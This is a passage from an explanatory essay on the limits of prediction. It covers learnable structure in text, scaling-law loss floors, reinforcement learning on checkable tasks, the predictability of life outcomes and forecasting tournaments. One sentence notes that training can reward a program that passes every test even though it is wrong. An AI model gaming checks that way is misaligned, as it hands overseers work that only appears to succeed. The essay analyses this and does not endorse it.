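The classical theorem still holds, however, for information about something outside the calculation. If *W* is a fact about the world, such as who will win an election, and a system computes *Z* from its existing data *X*, then *I*(*Z*;*W*) can't exceed *I*(*X*;*W*). More analysis of polling data may reveal a missed pattern, as with the factory's sensor logs, but only new observations can supply information the data lacks. Chess is an especially favourable case for self-play because the rules determine everything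 a player needs to know.

### How much structure is in text?

Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare web text, chess games and small images, with networks of up to 160 million adjustable numbers. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Structure was a tiny part of the total information in every dataset. More than 99% of the information in the images looked random, mostly because the exact brightness of each pixel is hard to predict.

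They also derived a formula for much larger datasets. Suppose that the reducible part of a network's loss falls with the number of training tokens *D* (the word fragments in which a language model reads) as (*D*₀/*D*)^*b*. The area under the learning curve then gives the structure in a dataset of *N* tokens, if computing power is unlimited:

*S* = (*b*/(1 − *b*)) × *D*₀^*b* × *N*^(1−*b*).

For language, published measurements give *b* = 0.285 and *D*₀ = 1.49 billion. With these values, a trillion tokens of text contain about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of structure, or about 3% of the total information. This is probably an overestimate, because the formula uses the simpler method.

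The amount of structure grows as *N*^0.715, a power law like the third case Bialek and his colleagues described. Ten times as much text would contain about five times as much structure, but structure's share of the total would fall from about 3% to just under 2%. If the formula holds, there is no sign that text will run out of structure, although each new page adds less than the one before.

That is a serious problem for the premise that learnable structure is finite. The premise is true for a fixed dataset, because even unlimited computation can extract only a limited amount of structure from it. But that limit rises as the dataset grows, and the formula gives no point at which it stops rising. The formula extends a trend measured over a limited range, though, so it can't show that the trend will continue forever. It also doesn't distinguish structure that helps to cure a disease from structure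 that helps to imitate an obscure novelist's style.

### How far to trust the measure

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. In one encouraging example, they found that an existing method, which selects training text whose loss is falling fastest, raised both epiplexity and performance on later tests in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

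*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tested the connection more directly by training separate models on five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity did better on seven other tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. But the correlation only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with only five kinds of text, one unusual result could change it a lot.

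Other researchers have proposed changes or additions to the measure. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a measure of how much structure is available in principle, which leaves out the resources irreversibly used up in learning it in a limited time. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) instead defines it as the mutual information between a system's internal state and the structure of its environment. This comes closer to what we want to know about AI, but researchers can calculate it only when they know what that structure is, as in an artificial test. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither of the original methods gives a signal that takes little compute and can directly train a network to learn more structure.

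In financial markets, the amount of structure left to learn also depends on other learners. Noguer i Alonso describes how a trader's advantage decays as competitors become able to find the same pattern and the market price comes to reflect it. The trader may be just as intelligent as before, but there is less left to exploit. This part of the work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how quickly such patterns disappear in real markets.

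Finzi and colleagues prove that datasets with high epiplexity exist, but the amount they guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Experiments with neural networks give much larger figures for text, and these figures count any pattern the networks miss as randomness.

The Rule 30 experiment shows how misleading that can be. The networks learned nothing, so the estimate was maximum entropy. But anyone who knows the rule can predict the row exactly by updating 64 cells 48 times, which takes 3,072 simple operations, far fewer than the networks used. The networks had at most nine layers and could not write out intermediate steps, so their design was a greater obstacle than their computing budget. Some of the apparent randomness in images and text may likewise be structure that these networks were poorly designed to find.

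## Does the floor in language-model scaling laws mark a ceiling?

The estimate that a trillion tokens of text contain about 11 gigabytes of structure is based only on the loss that more training can remove. Researchers who fit curves to a network's loss also estimate a floor, the loss that would remain however large the model. If today's models are already close to this floor, they may have little left to learn from text.

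### The formula

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each prediction is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of 25% has an average loss of 1.39 nats, and one that always gives it 50% has an average loss of 0.69 nats.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the loss roughly follows

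*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. Hoffmann and colleagues identify this loss with the entropy of natural text and estimate it at 1.69 nats per token.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit using 240 data points recovered from the colours of a published graph. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the old figure of 1.69.

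Like the Brier score, the loss splits into a floor and a penalty for wrong probabilities. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that more parameters and more data reduce only the penalty. The floor depends on how much text the model can use to predict the next token.

### How much loss is left?

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the two versions of the formula gives the following.

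| Nats per token | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Share of the total above the floor | 12% | 8% |

Under the corrected fit, Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and a perfect predictor would give it about 16%. This is a gap in loss of 0.157 nats per token. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data would take about 100 times the computation and reduce the gap to 0.069 nats.

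The gap is small for each token, but over a passage of 1,000 tokens it adds up to 157 nats, so the perfect predictor would give the passage about 10⁶⁸ times the probability that Chinchilla does.

### How uncertain is the floor?

Nobody has observed the floor. Researchers estimate it from models whose losses are all above it, by calculating where the curve would level off if it continued forever. The two fits above used much the same experiments, yet their estimates of how much Chinchilla's loss could still fall differ by almost half.

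The floor is hard to estimate partly because a curve with a high floor and a steep approach can look very like one with a low floor and a gentle approach. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six models with and without a floor, and the exponent, which sets the curve's steepness, changed by nearly a factor of two. Longer texts don't quickly settle the matter either, because estimates of the entropy of language converge extremely slowly as the text gets longer, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

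Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give the most recent estimate in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They fitted a single floor to the losses of five families of models on recent web pages, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Their best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, where a byte is roughly one character of English. The fit gave a range of 0.260 to 0.352, but they lowered the upper limit to 0.334 because an existing model had already reached that loss on the same text.

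The best estimate implies that about 5% of that model's loss is removable, but the range runs from zero to 22%. That range is wide enough to fit both the claim that the best models have nearly exhausted web text and the claim that they have a long way to go.

Researchers can detect some removable loss without knowing the floor by combining the predictions of several models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed used in training. The loss fell from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, so at least 0.011 nats per byte of the original loss was above the floor. That is less than a tenth of the estimated distance to the floor, but the method cannot detect mistakes that all three models share.

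### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951. He showed people a passage from a book, asked them to guess the next letter until they got it right, and counted the guesses. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives his bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978 Cover and King had people gamble on the next letter of the same text, and put the upper bound at 1.25.

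Comparing these figures with the scaling laws requires multiplying nats by 1.44 to get bits, then dividing by the number of characters per token, which averages roughly four in English.

| Estimate | As published | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 nats per token | about 0.61 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 nats per token | about 0.66 |
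| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 0.317 nats per byte (0.260 to 0.334) | about 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) |

The newest estimate is below Shannon's lower bound, but the two don't contradict each other. Shannon's subjects saw at most about 100 letters of one book, while the models saw up to about 1,000 tokens of a web page, and more context makes the next letter easier to guess.

The conversion matters because figures per token can mislead. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimated the limits that four models approach on the same web text as the context gets longer. The model with the highest limit per token, 2.70 nats, had the lowest limit per character, 0.71 bits, because its tokens were longer. The four limits ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character even though the text was the same, so they do not depend on the text alone.

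Experiments like Shannon's also measure how well people predict text. Cover and King's gamblers achieved about 1.25 bits per character, whereas Chinchilla scored 0.667 bits per byte on a collection of web pages. The texts differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that models were well ahead of people at this task by 2022. So for next-letter prediction, at least, the ceiling is well above human performance.

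### Where the curve comes from

If the shape of the curve comes from language, it should give some idea of what remains to be learned. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the uneven frequency of words: a few are very common and most are rare, so a text keeps introducing new words as it gets longer. If the information in a text grows in a similar way, a learner with limited data will improve along a power law.

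Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and predict the exponent for data. Their argument has three steps:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, as *n*^(−β). A training set of *P* tokens has sampling noise of about 1/√*P*, so the learner can detect links only up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2β)).
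2. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as the learner uses more context, with the excess shrinking as *n*^(−γ).
3. Putting the first result into the second, the excess loss shrinks as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

When both exponents were measured on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, the predicted slope closely matched the learning curves of models trained from scratch. For Wikipedia, γ is about 0.265, so doubling the usable context removes about 17% of the excess.

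On this account, more data helps mainly because it reveals weaker links across longer stretches of text. This plausibly describes what large models still have to learn, but Cagnetta and colleagues tested it only on small datasets. Their theory doesn't predict the height of the floor.

### Is a small gap a small amount to learn?

The argument for a nearby ceiling is that whatever models have left to learn from text must be minor. Chinchilla's loss was within about 8% of the floor in 2022, the best models since then are probably closer, and each further reduction takes many times more computation.

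But the loss gives every token equal weight, and abilities don't matter in proportion to how often they appear. Suppose a skill affects only one token in 100,000, such as the last line of a difficult calculation, and a model gives the right token a probability of 1% without the skill and 90% with it. Learning the skill lowers the loss on that token by ln(90), or 4.5 nats, but lowers the average loss by only 0.000045 nats per token. Chinchilla's remaining gap of 0.157 nats per token has room for almost 3,500 such skills.

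With Chinchilla, a small drop in loss came with a large gain in ability. Its loss on web pages was 0.667 bits per byte, 3.5% lower than the 0.691 of Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher's.

None of this proves that models would gain valuable skills by reducing the remaining loss. That loss may come largely from trivia, such as dates and serial numbers that appear on only one page. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models grow, their disagreements fade faster on easy tokens than on hard ones, so hard tokens make up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. This is only a partial clue to what the remaining loss contains, because hard tokens may still be unimportant.

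The floor also varies with the kind of text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code and 1.111 on a collection of computer-generated maths problems. The loss on the maths problems is high partly because nobody can predict which numbers the next question will contain. That uncertainty raises the floor, so a model could be perfect at arithmetic and still have a high loss on this text.

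### Predictors and imitators

Another common argument for a ceiling is that people wrote the training text, so a model that learns to imitate it can't become more capable than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, just as working out the culprit in a detective novel can be harder than choosing one.

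Text often records the results of work that is hard to reproduce. Scientists run an experiment and copy down the result, but a model reading their paper has to predict the result from the description of the method. A writer may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Anyone can make a mistake, but predicting which one a particular person will make requires a detailed understanding of that person.

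Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. He acknowledges that no realistic model could factor large products. The example shows that "floor" can mean either the true entropy of the text or the limit estimated by fitting a curve to real models' losses. Given the product, the factors have a true entropy of zero, but the fitted floor would include them as if they were random, like the output of a good pseudorandom generator. The fitted floor can therefore be well above the true entropy, and better methods might get below it.

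In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky claims that the model's task is harder than being a human. One objection in the discussion was that human brains also predict, and that predicting everything that reaches the eye would be just as hard as predicting the internet. Yudkowsky replied that he did not mean to deny this, only to answer the claim that training on human text can't produce abilities that humans lack.

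Another commenter objected that rewarding better prediction doesn't guarantee that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, will achieve it. This is right. Yudkowsky shows that human ability isn't a natural stopping point for text prediction, but he gives no reason to expect any particular model to pass it.

A model can also predict more than its writing shows. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors. If she plays the part faithfully, the audience sees the errors and not her ability. A pure text predictor asked a hard question will likewise tend to give the answer that people would have written, even when that answer is wrong.

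### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers can get around this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the task is to solve a maths problem with a known answer or to write a program that passes a set of tests, a computer can check each attempt, so the model no longer has to match what a person wrote.

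Suppose 20% of the people who discuss a puzzle online give the right answer and 80% give the same wrong one. A perfect text predictor gives the right answer a probability of 20%, and its loss is at the floor of 0.50 nats. If reinforcement learning then raises that probability to 99%, the model becomes much better at the puzzle but much worse at predicting what people write, and its loss on the online text rises to 3.69 nats, more than seven times the floor.

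In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That soon changed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it worked solutions. During training, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from about 16% to 71% on a competition for strong American high-school students.

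Researchers dispute how much of such a gain is new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. In those experiments, the training mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally.

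One limit that replaces the text floor is that a model learning from success has to succeed sometimes. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will get about ten successes from 1,000 attempts, but one that solves it once in a billion will almost certainly get none. Developers can start with easier problems or give credit for partial progress, but somebody has to find a series of steps, each of which the model can sometimes complete.

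The quality of the check matters too, because training will reward a program that passes every test even if it is wrong. Barak and Edelman note that present training methods suit short-term goals, which people can evaluate, better than long-term strategies, which nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried them out. A check can take seconds, as when a computer verifies a proof, or years, as in a drug trial.

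Finally, forecasts of world events can be checked, but each outcome is partly luck, and checking can't remove that irreducible uncertainty. Suppose each event in an independent series has a 65% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 65% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score is lower by only 0.0025 on average, and it takes roughly 1,500 resolved questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Maths problems have no such noise, which is one reason to expect this kind of training to advance much faster in mathematics than in forecasting.

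## How predictable are people's lives and choices?

A forecast about a child's life may take years to check, whereas a weather forecast can be checked within days. Researchers also can't repeat a childhood to test the forecast again. They therefore test a method on many lives at once, and score it on people whose outcomes were not used to develop it.

### 160 teams and six outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how families were doing when a child was 15. The data came from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, many of them with unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. Over time they also interviewed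 teachers, other carers and the children. They visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and measured their height and weight. This produced 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, although about 73% of the entries were blank.

The teams predicted six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest. The organisers kept the final test answers hidden until the competition ended in August 2017. By then, 160 teams had submitted valid entries.

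The score, R², compares a model's squared error with that of predicting the average for everyone. A model that does no better than this scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is a rescaled Brier score. Predictions based on the factory inspection, which cut the best Brier score from 0.21 to 0.06, would have an R² of 0.71.

The best scores in the Challenge were far lower than that, at 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*). For grades, which run from 1 to 4, an R² of 0.19 means the typical error fell from about 0.65 points to 0.59.

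The organisers also ran a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9. This regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (Domingue, Rahal and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for the three yes-or-no outcomes.

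| Outcome | How common | R² with four variables | Best R² | IMV of the best entry over the four variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | 21% | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Job training | 23% | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Eviction | 6% | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.005 |

The last column expresses the improvement as winnings from a bet. Suppose one person sets odds that would be fair if the four-variable regression were right, and another bets against them using the best entry. The IMV is roughly what the second person wins, on average, per dollar staked. For job loss that is one cent, about the same as a casino's edge at blackjack. A casino makes money on so small an edge because it takes many bets. An agency that deals with thousands of families might also gain from a slightly better model, though it would still know very little about any one family.

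The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them barely helped. The data may still have contained useful patterns that no team found. Every team learned from the same families, only about 1,200 of which had a recorded grade average, so all 160 teams would have missed any pattern too faint to detect in that many cases.

The teams also failed on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes. This would happen even with the best possible forecasts. If the best forecast for every family is a 6% chance of eviction, the squared error is 0.88 for each family that faces eviction and 0.004 for every other family.

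### Where the predictions went wrong

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families, reported in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best entry's prediction. The main interviewer in each case did not know how the child had done.

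They divide the expected squared error into two parts. If *Y* is the child's grade average, *X* is everything recorded up to age 9, and *f*(*X*) is the model's prediction, then

expected squared error = E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y*|*X*))²].

The first part, which they call irreducible error, is the spread of grades among children with identical records. The second, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for such children. The Brier score splits the same way, into *p*(1 − *p*) and (*p* − *q*)².

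The interviews suggest three sources of irreducible error. One is events that happen after the records end. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, and the model predicted a grade average of 3.06. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella's average at 15 was 1.50. A boy called Charles got 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 because he was doing online school in the basement that term and often played video games there. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

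Another source of prediction error is information that interviewers could have recorded but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

Finally, the survey sometimes measured the right thing too crudely. Hennessey, aged 9, said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

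A better survey at age 9 could record everything except the events that happen later. Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights count as irreducible error only because the survey did not record them.

Lundberg and colleagues don't estimate how large each part is. The best entry left 81% of the variation in grades unexplained, which could be mostly irreducible error or include a good deal of learning error. The interviews can't settle this either, because they covered only forty families, many of them picked because the model had failed. They show what kinds of thing go wrong, but not how often. In hindsight, Bella's grades seem to follow from her father's death, but other children lose a parent and keep their grades up. Knowing about the death in advance would have improved the forecast without making it certain.

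### Too few lives to learn from

Adding Lola's neighbour to the survey would reduce irreducible error, but it could make learning harder. Every new question splits people into smaller groups, so the model has fewer examples of each. Just 33 yes-or-no questions have more possible sets of answers than there are people alive, and the Challenge had 12,942 variables.

A model doesn't need an example of every combination of variables if researchers assume that the variables act in simple ways, but those assumptions have to be very strong. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and allows only straight-line effects and interactions between pairs. That still leaves 500,500 numbers to estimate from about 2,000 families.

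Data on more families would help with this, and so would knowledge from outside the dataset. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that experts have such knowledge about the course of a life, but a language model that has read millions of accounts of other people's lives might have some. The Challenge's entrants had no such model in 2017, so their results are weak evidence of how well one would do.

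Lundberg and colleagues expect that predictions from long-running surveys will usually be poor, though they call this speculation. They expect exceptions when the forecast covers a very short time, such as a day, or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its next one.

Even when outcomes are hard to predict, people may predict them much less accurately than is possible. The Challenge compared complicated models with a simple regression, and human judgement may be worse than both. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues for American bail decisions, where a judge has to predict how a defendant will behave before trial. Replacing the judges with a machine-learning model could mean 40% fewer people in jail before trial, with no increase in crime. If that estimate is right, the judges' predictions could have been much better, even though nobody can be sure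 what any one defendant will do.

### Richer records

Governments hold far more records than any survey can collect. The best-known attempt to use them for prediction is life2vec, a model that Savcisens and colleagues describe in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024). They trained it on Danish registry data, treating a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. One of its main tasks was to predict which people would die within a few years.

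Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, contrast the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge with newer work, including life2vec, that they say begins to allow high accuracy. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the tasks are so different. Early death has more strong, well-recorded warning signs, such as serious illness, than a teenager's grades in a particular term. The Danish data used for life2vec also cover a whole population, while the Challenge covered a few thousand urban families.

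The measures differ too. A model that predicts "no eviction" for every family in the Challenge is right 94% of the time, but its R² is about zero. High accuracy on one outcome therefore can't be compared with a low R² on another. To find out what registry data add, researchers would have to predict the same outcomes for the same people, once from the survey and once from the registers. Lundberg and colleagues warn that the registers might not give better predictions, because administrative records can hold fewer useful facts than a survey designed for the purpose. Registers are also unlikely to mention people like Lola's neighbour.

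Text is another source of predictive information. Yan and Rahal cite work that uses children's autobiographical essays. Domingue and colleagues report that adding the topics of college application essays to test scores improved predictions of whether an applicant's family had an above-average income, with an IMV of 0.073. That is seven times the gain for predicting job losses in the Challenge. But an essay can easily reveal an applicant's present circumstances, including family income. Forecasting the applicant's own income at 40 would be much harder.

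The same is true of medicine, where some IMVs are far higher. Early detection of diabetes in clinical data has an IMV of 0.62 compared with knowing only how common the disease is. Domingue and colleagues think results like this reflect the value of what a clinic can measure. They show that people are quite predictable when someone measures a process close to the outcome, but not that a clinic could have foreseen the illness ten years earlier.

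### Can any study find the ceiling?

Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know whether a forecast is as accurate as possible. The remaining error may be due to chance, or to missing information that nobody has yet thought to collect. They divide the removable error into three parts: an imperfect model, poorly chosen or poorly measured inputs, and a poor measure of the outcome. Until researchers have removed all three, they can say only that an outcome is hard to predict with current data and technology.

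If Bella's father died of an undiagnosed illness, a medical scan years earlier might have given a warning, but if he died in an accident, it could not have. The survey data would look the same in both cases.

How predictable an outcome is depends partly on how it is measured. Charles had one bad term, which happened to be the one that counted. Suppose that half of the variation in a single term's grades comes from temporary causes like his, which are independent from term to term. Averaging grades over eight terms would reduce that half to a sixteenth of the original variation, and the total from 1 to 0.5625. The same predictions that explained 0.19 of the original variation would then have an R² of 0.19/0.5625, or 0.34. Seasonal weather forecasts gain from averaging in the same way. Yan and Rahal make a similar point about births, that whether somebody will have a child may be easier to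 predict than when.

Their argument is right about the absolute ceiling, but it goes too far if it suggests that no ceiling can ever be measured. We can sometimes measure the ceiling for a stated body of information if we have many cases in which that information is identical. If we know only a few broad facts about each family, thousands of families fall into a modest number of groups, and the spread of outcomes within a group directly shows how much those facts leave undetermined. With 12,942 variables, no two families are alike, so the method fails.

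An experimenter can get round this by running the same situation more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did so in their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. They ran several separate copies of an online market where visitors could listen to and download the same set of unfamiliar songs. Visitors could see how popular each song had been with earlier visitors to their copy. Some songs became hits in one copy and not in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could end up almost anywhere.

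Suppose a song's share of downloads is 2% in one copy, 4% in another and 9% in a third. The best single forecast from the song alone is the average, 5%, and its typical error is about 2.9 percentage points. Even a more intelligent forecaster could not reduce that error by studying the melody or lyrics, because they were the same in every copy.

It is still a ceiling only for forecasts based on one set of information. A forecaster who knew the tastes of the first hundred visitors might do better, and so might one who waited a day and looked at the early downloads. In a market where people copy one another, a small early lead can grow, much as a small error grows in a chaotic system, so the outcome is hard to predict at the start but becomes steadily easier.

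Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to estimate how accurately anyone could predict events that cannot be rerun. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) examines how far posts spread on Twitter. Even with extensive data about users, content and past success, their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network, where they knew the rules exactly. Near-perfect prediction was possible in principle, but only if the forecaster knew the quality of each post almost perfectly and the posts differed very little. Small departures from these conditions greatly reduced the achievable accuracy.

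The forecaster in these simulations has a perfect model, as in the paired runs behind the two-week weather limit. The limit they find applies to the real network only as far as it resembles the simulated one. Together with Music Lab, the simulations make a good case that popularity can't be predicted well before anyone has reacted. They are much weaker evidence about grades or evictions, which depend less on strangers copying one another.

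### Chaos inside the brain

Some of people's unpredictability may come from their brains. In its discussion of chaos and AI safety, AI Impacts notes that single neurons, small networks of neurons and networks in the sense organs can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. Recordings from the whole brain are also unpredictable, but it is hard to tell whether chaos or noise is the cause.

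In chaotic neurons, a small error typically takes less than a second to grow by a factor of about 2.7, a period known as the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

One second is a little too strict, because a very accurate copy would stay close for several Lyapunov times. By the horizon formula, an error that starts ten billion times smaller than the largest tolerable error takes ln(10¹⁰), or about 23, Lyapunov times to grow that large. If each Lyapunov time is less than a second, the copy stays close for less than 23 seconds. That is still far too short to predict a brain's exact activity for a day, and brain emulation faces the same problem if its purpose is to forecast what a particular person will do.

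AI Impacts also suggests that chaos must be useful to the brain, since evolution would probably have removed it otherwise. This is a guess, and chaos could equally be a harmless side effect of something else neurons do.

AI Impacts admits that the argument seems to prove too much, because people successfully predict one another all the time. It offers three reasons why they can. The parts of the brain that matter for a given action may not be behaving chaotically. Where they are, the statistics of the chaos may be stable, so the average behaviour is predictable even though the details aren't. People can also put themselves in someone else's place, using a brain that works much like that person's.

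Rules of thumb about people in general, or about one person's habits, may therefore predict behaviour better than a model of every neuron, just as historical averages beat a detailed weather model beyond its forecast horizon. If so, an AI system would have to rely on such rules too, though it might find better ones than people have. AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear, but persuasion may not require an exact prediction of anyone's response.

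### A choice is not a brain state

An enormous number of brain states lead to the same choice. Someone offered either $10 or $100, with no strings attached, will take the $100, and we can predict this without knowing what any neuron is doing.

Chaos makes a choice hardest to predict when the options are evenly matched. Suppose that chaos always gives a person's preference a random push, drawn from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the person prefers tea to coffee by 3 units, they will choose tea 99.9% of the time. If they prefer it by half a unit, they will choose tea 69% of the time. If they have no preference, nobody can predict their choice with better than 50% accuracy.

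People's choices are also harder to predict further ahead. Yan and Rahal remark that it is easier to predict how somebody will vote at the next election than three elections from now. A Lyapunov time of under a second can't explain that difference, since both elections are millions of Lyapunov times away. Voters' habits and loyalties last for years, and when they do change, the cause is more likely to be a new job, a new candidate or a war.

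Party loyalty also shows how much predictability depends on society. Domingue and colleagues used only age, sex and race to predict which American party people identified with. In 1976, these three facts improved predictions only slightly over knowing just how popular the parties were, with an IMV of 0.026. The IMV had risen to 0.256 by 1991, and since 2000 it has been between about 0.15 and 0.2. People's brains can hardly have become much less chaotic between 1976 and 1991, but the parties had come to divide more sharply along demographic lines, which made the same three facts better predictors.

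## How close are the best forecasters to the limit on world events?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political and economic experts to put probabilities on future events. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did little better than random guessing. Accuracy fell for events further in the future, and was close to chance by about five years ahead.

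That could mean that world events are unpredictable, or only that these experts were bad at predicting them. A later tournament helped distinguish between the two explanations. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, had five teams forecast the answers to hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. Its most accurate members, roughly the top 2%, became known as superforecasters. Most of them stayed near the top in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

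Mellers and colleagues measured superforecasters' advantage over regular forecasters in a 2015 study. According to the Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore well short of the limit at 300 days, because other people with access to the same news did much better.

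Tetlock divides questions by how much skill can help. A simple rule answers clock-like questions, such as the time of the next eclipse, while no method beats guessing on cloud-like ones. Skill helps in the middle range, and IARPA's organisers chose their questions from it. Most were about events between a month and a year ahead, and a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Such tournaments, including the recent ones with AI, provide little evidence about questions outside the middle range.

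### A prediction that people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events. They expect this to hold particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when they have simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on irreducible uncertainty. In chess, people are limited by how slowly they calculate, so machines far surpassed them. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. They argue that chance in the events themselves limits forecasting accuracy and causes most of the remaining error, and that trained people are "essentially near that limit". They admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for small human failings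 such as poor calibration (stating probabilities that don't match how often events happen).

The prediction would be wrong if AI clearly and repeatedly beat a well-equipped team of trained people, but not if it only beat ordinary forecasters or narrowly beat a superforecaster.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute maintains ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

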